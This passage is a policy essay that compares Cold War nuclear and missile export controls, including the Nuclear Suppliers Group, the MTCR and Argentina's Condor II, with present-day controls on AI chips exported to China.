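Kemp says that ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges in the 1970s and 1980s. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the remaining difficulty is running a research programme, which defeated Libya and possibly Iraq. He would keep controls on the technology because they add to the difficulties of badly organised programmes and limit access to better centrifuges. Jenkins adds that the controls delay a state, since it has to develop the centrifuges itself and find out why they fail.

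If Kemp is right, most states that could have built a bomb chose not to, and denying technology cannot be the main reason there are so few nuclear powers. Kemp points to good relations with the United States, the absence of a serious threat and the weapon's stigma. Gheorghe would answer that about a dozen states were seeking the bomb, or the means to build one quickly, between 1975 and 1980, and that many would probably have succeeded without the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The two accounts are more compatible than they appear, because a state that could not buy a finished plant had to spend years building one, and during those years its government could lose interest, run out of money or give in to an ally.

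### Missile exports and the Condor II

In 1987 seven Western governments formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a non-binding understanding among suppliers to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of the parts to make them. Argentina was then developing the Condor II, which was meant to carry about the same load for up to 1,000 kilometres. Egypt and Iraq were partners in the project, and West European companies supplied much of the technology.

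The Condor II project collapsed within a few years, and no complete missile ever flew. In 1988 American investigators broke up a scheme to smuggle missile materials to Egypt, which then withdrew. European governments put more pressure on their companies. Argentina cancelled the missile in 1991, gave up the main components and joined the MTCR in 1993.

Argentina could not make some of the missile's most difficult parts, and the new controls arrived when it needed them. The shortage lasted until a government came to power that did not want the missile, which is good evidence that denial can work. But that government had other reasons to stop. Prices in Argentina rose by more than 3,000 per cent in 1989, and its foreign partners were no longer paying. President Carlos Menem, who took office that year, wanted American support for his economic plans and civilian control over the air force, which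 ran the project, and Washington pressed him to end it. The controls made the missile slower and more expensive to develop when Argentina could least afford it, but they probably would not have stopped a richer or more determined government.

North Korea was determined enough to develop missiles despite the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It also sold them abroad, so buyers refused by Western companies could turn to it instead. Ellis (2001) finds in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that the usual controls hardly affected such suppliers, although they could sometimes slow a programme or raise its cost.

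The main multilateral rule from these years is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, under which states voluntarily report their missile programmes and announce launches in advance. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) describes it as a way to attract more members than the MTCR by requiring less of them. Critics still see both as tools that states with missiles use against states without them. India made the same complaint about nuclear inspections in the 1950s.

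### Where the comparison with chips fails

Gheorghe counted 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants worldwide over 75 years. Inspectors can visit that many sites, and few companies lose business when a government blocks a sale. AI chips number in the millions, and nearly all are in civilian hands. Officials enforcing chip controls therefore have far more goods to track and face lobbying from far more companies.

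AI models are also easier to copy than weapons. The Soviet Union had the American bomb design but still needed four years to build the reactor and plants that made the plutonium. A military can run a copied model on a few chips. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear weapons, and that AI can change faster than diplomats negotiate.

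The two export-control cases are also a poor guide to a rival of China's size. Argentina and South Korea depended on foreign suppliers and American goodwill, whereas China has its own chip industry and a market that foreign companies want. The NSG worked as well as it did because both superpowers enforced it. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, contrasts that cooperation with the group's current disputes. With chips, one great power is trying to restrict the other, which is a bad basis for a supplier cartel according to Gheorghe's theory. Péczeli points out that Russia and China belong to some export-control groups, so Western governments cannot use those groups against them.

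Chip controls have one advantage over nuclear controls because the best AI chips keep improving, which helps the controls hold back the most advanced hacking models. As Kemp observes, the technology needed for a nuclear weapon has stood still while ordinary states have become more skilled, so denial was bound to weaken. Self-guiding drones are more like Kemp's basic centrifuge, because they need only a small, fixed amount of computing.

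Despite these differences, the earlier cases still show that extra time did not produce an agreement when the leading state would not give up what it valued or the weaker one would not accept the terms. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked with more than half of the American nuclear monopoly still to run, and in 1970 they failed to agree even though they had time and a proposal to ban the new missiles. Because the Soviet Union was also a large industrial power, China's size is no reason to dismiss this lesson. The civilian market and the ease of copying models only shorten the time available. The NPT was more durable, and it offered countries without the weapon something they wanted in return. The United States has made China no comparable offer on military AI.
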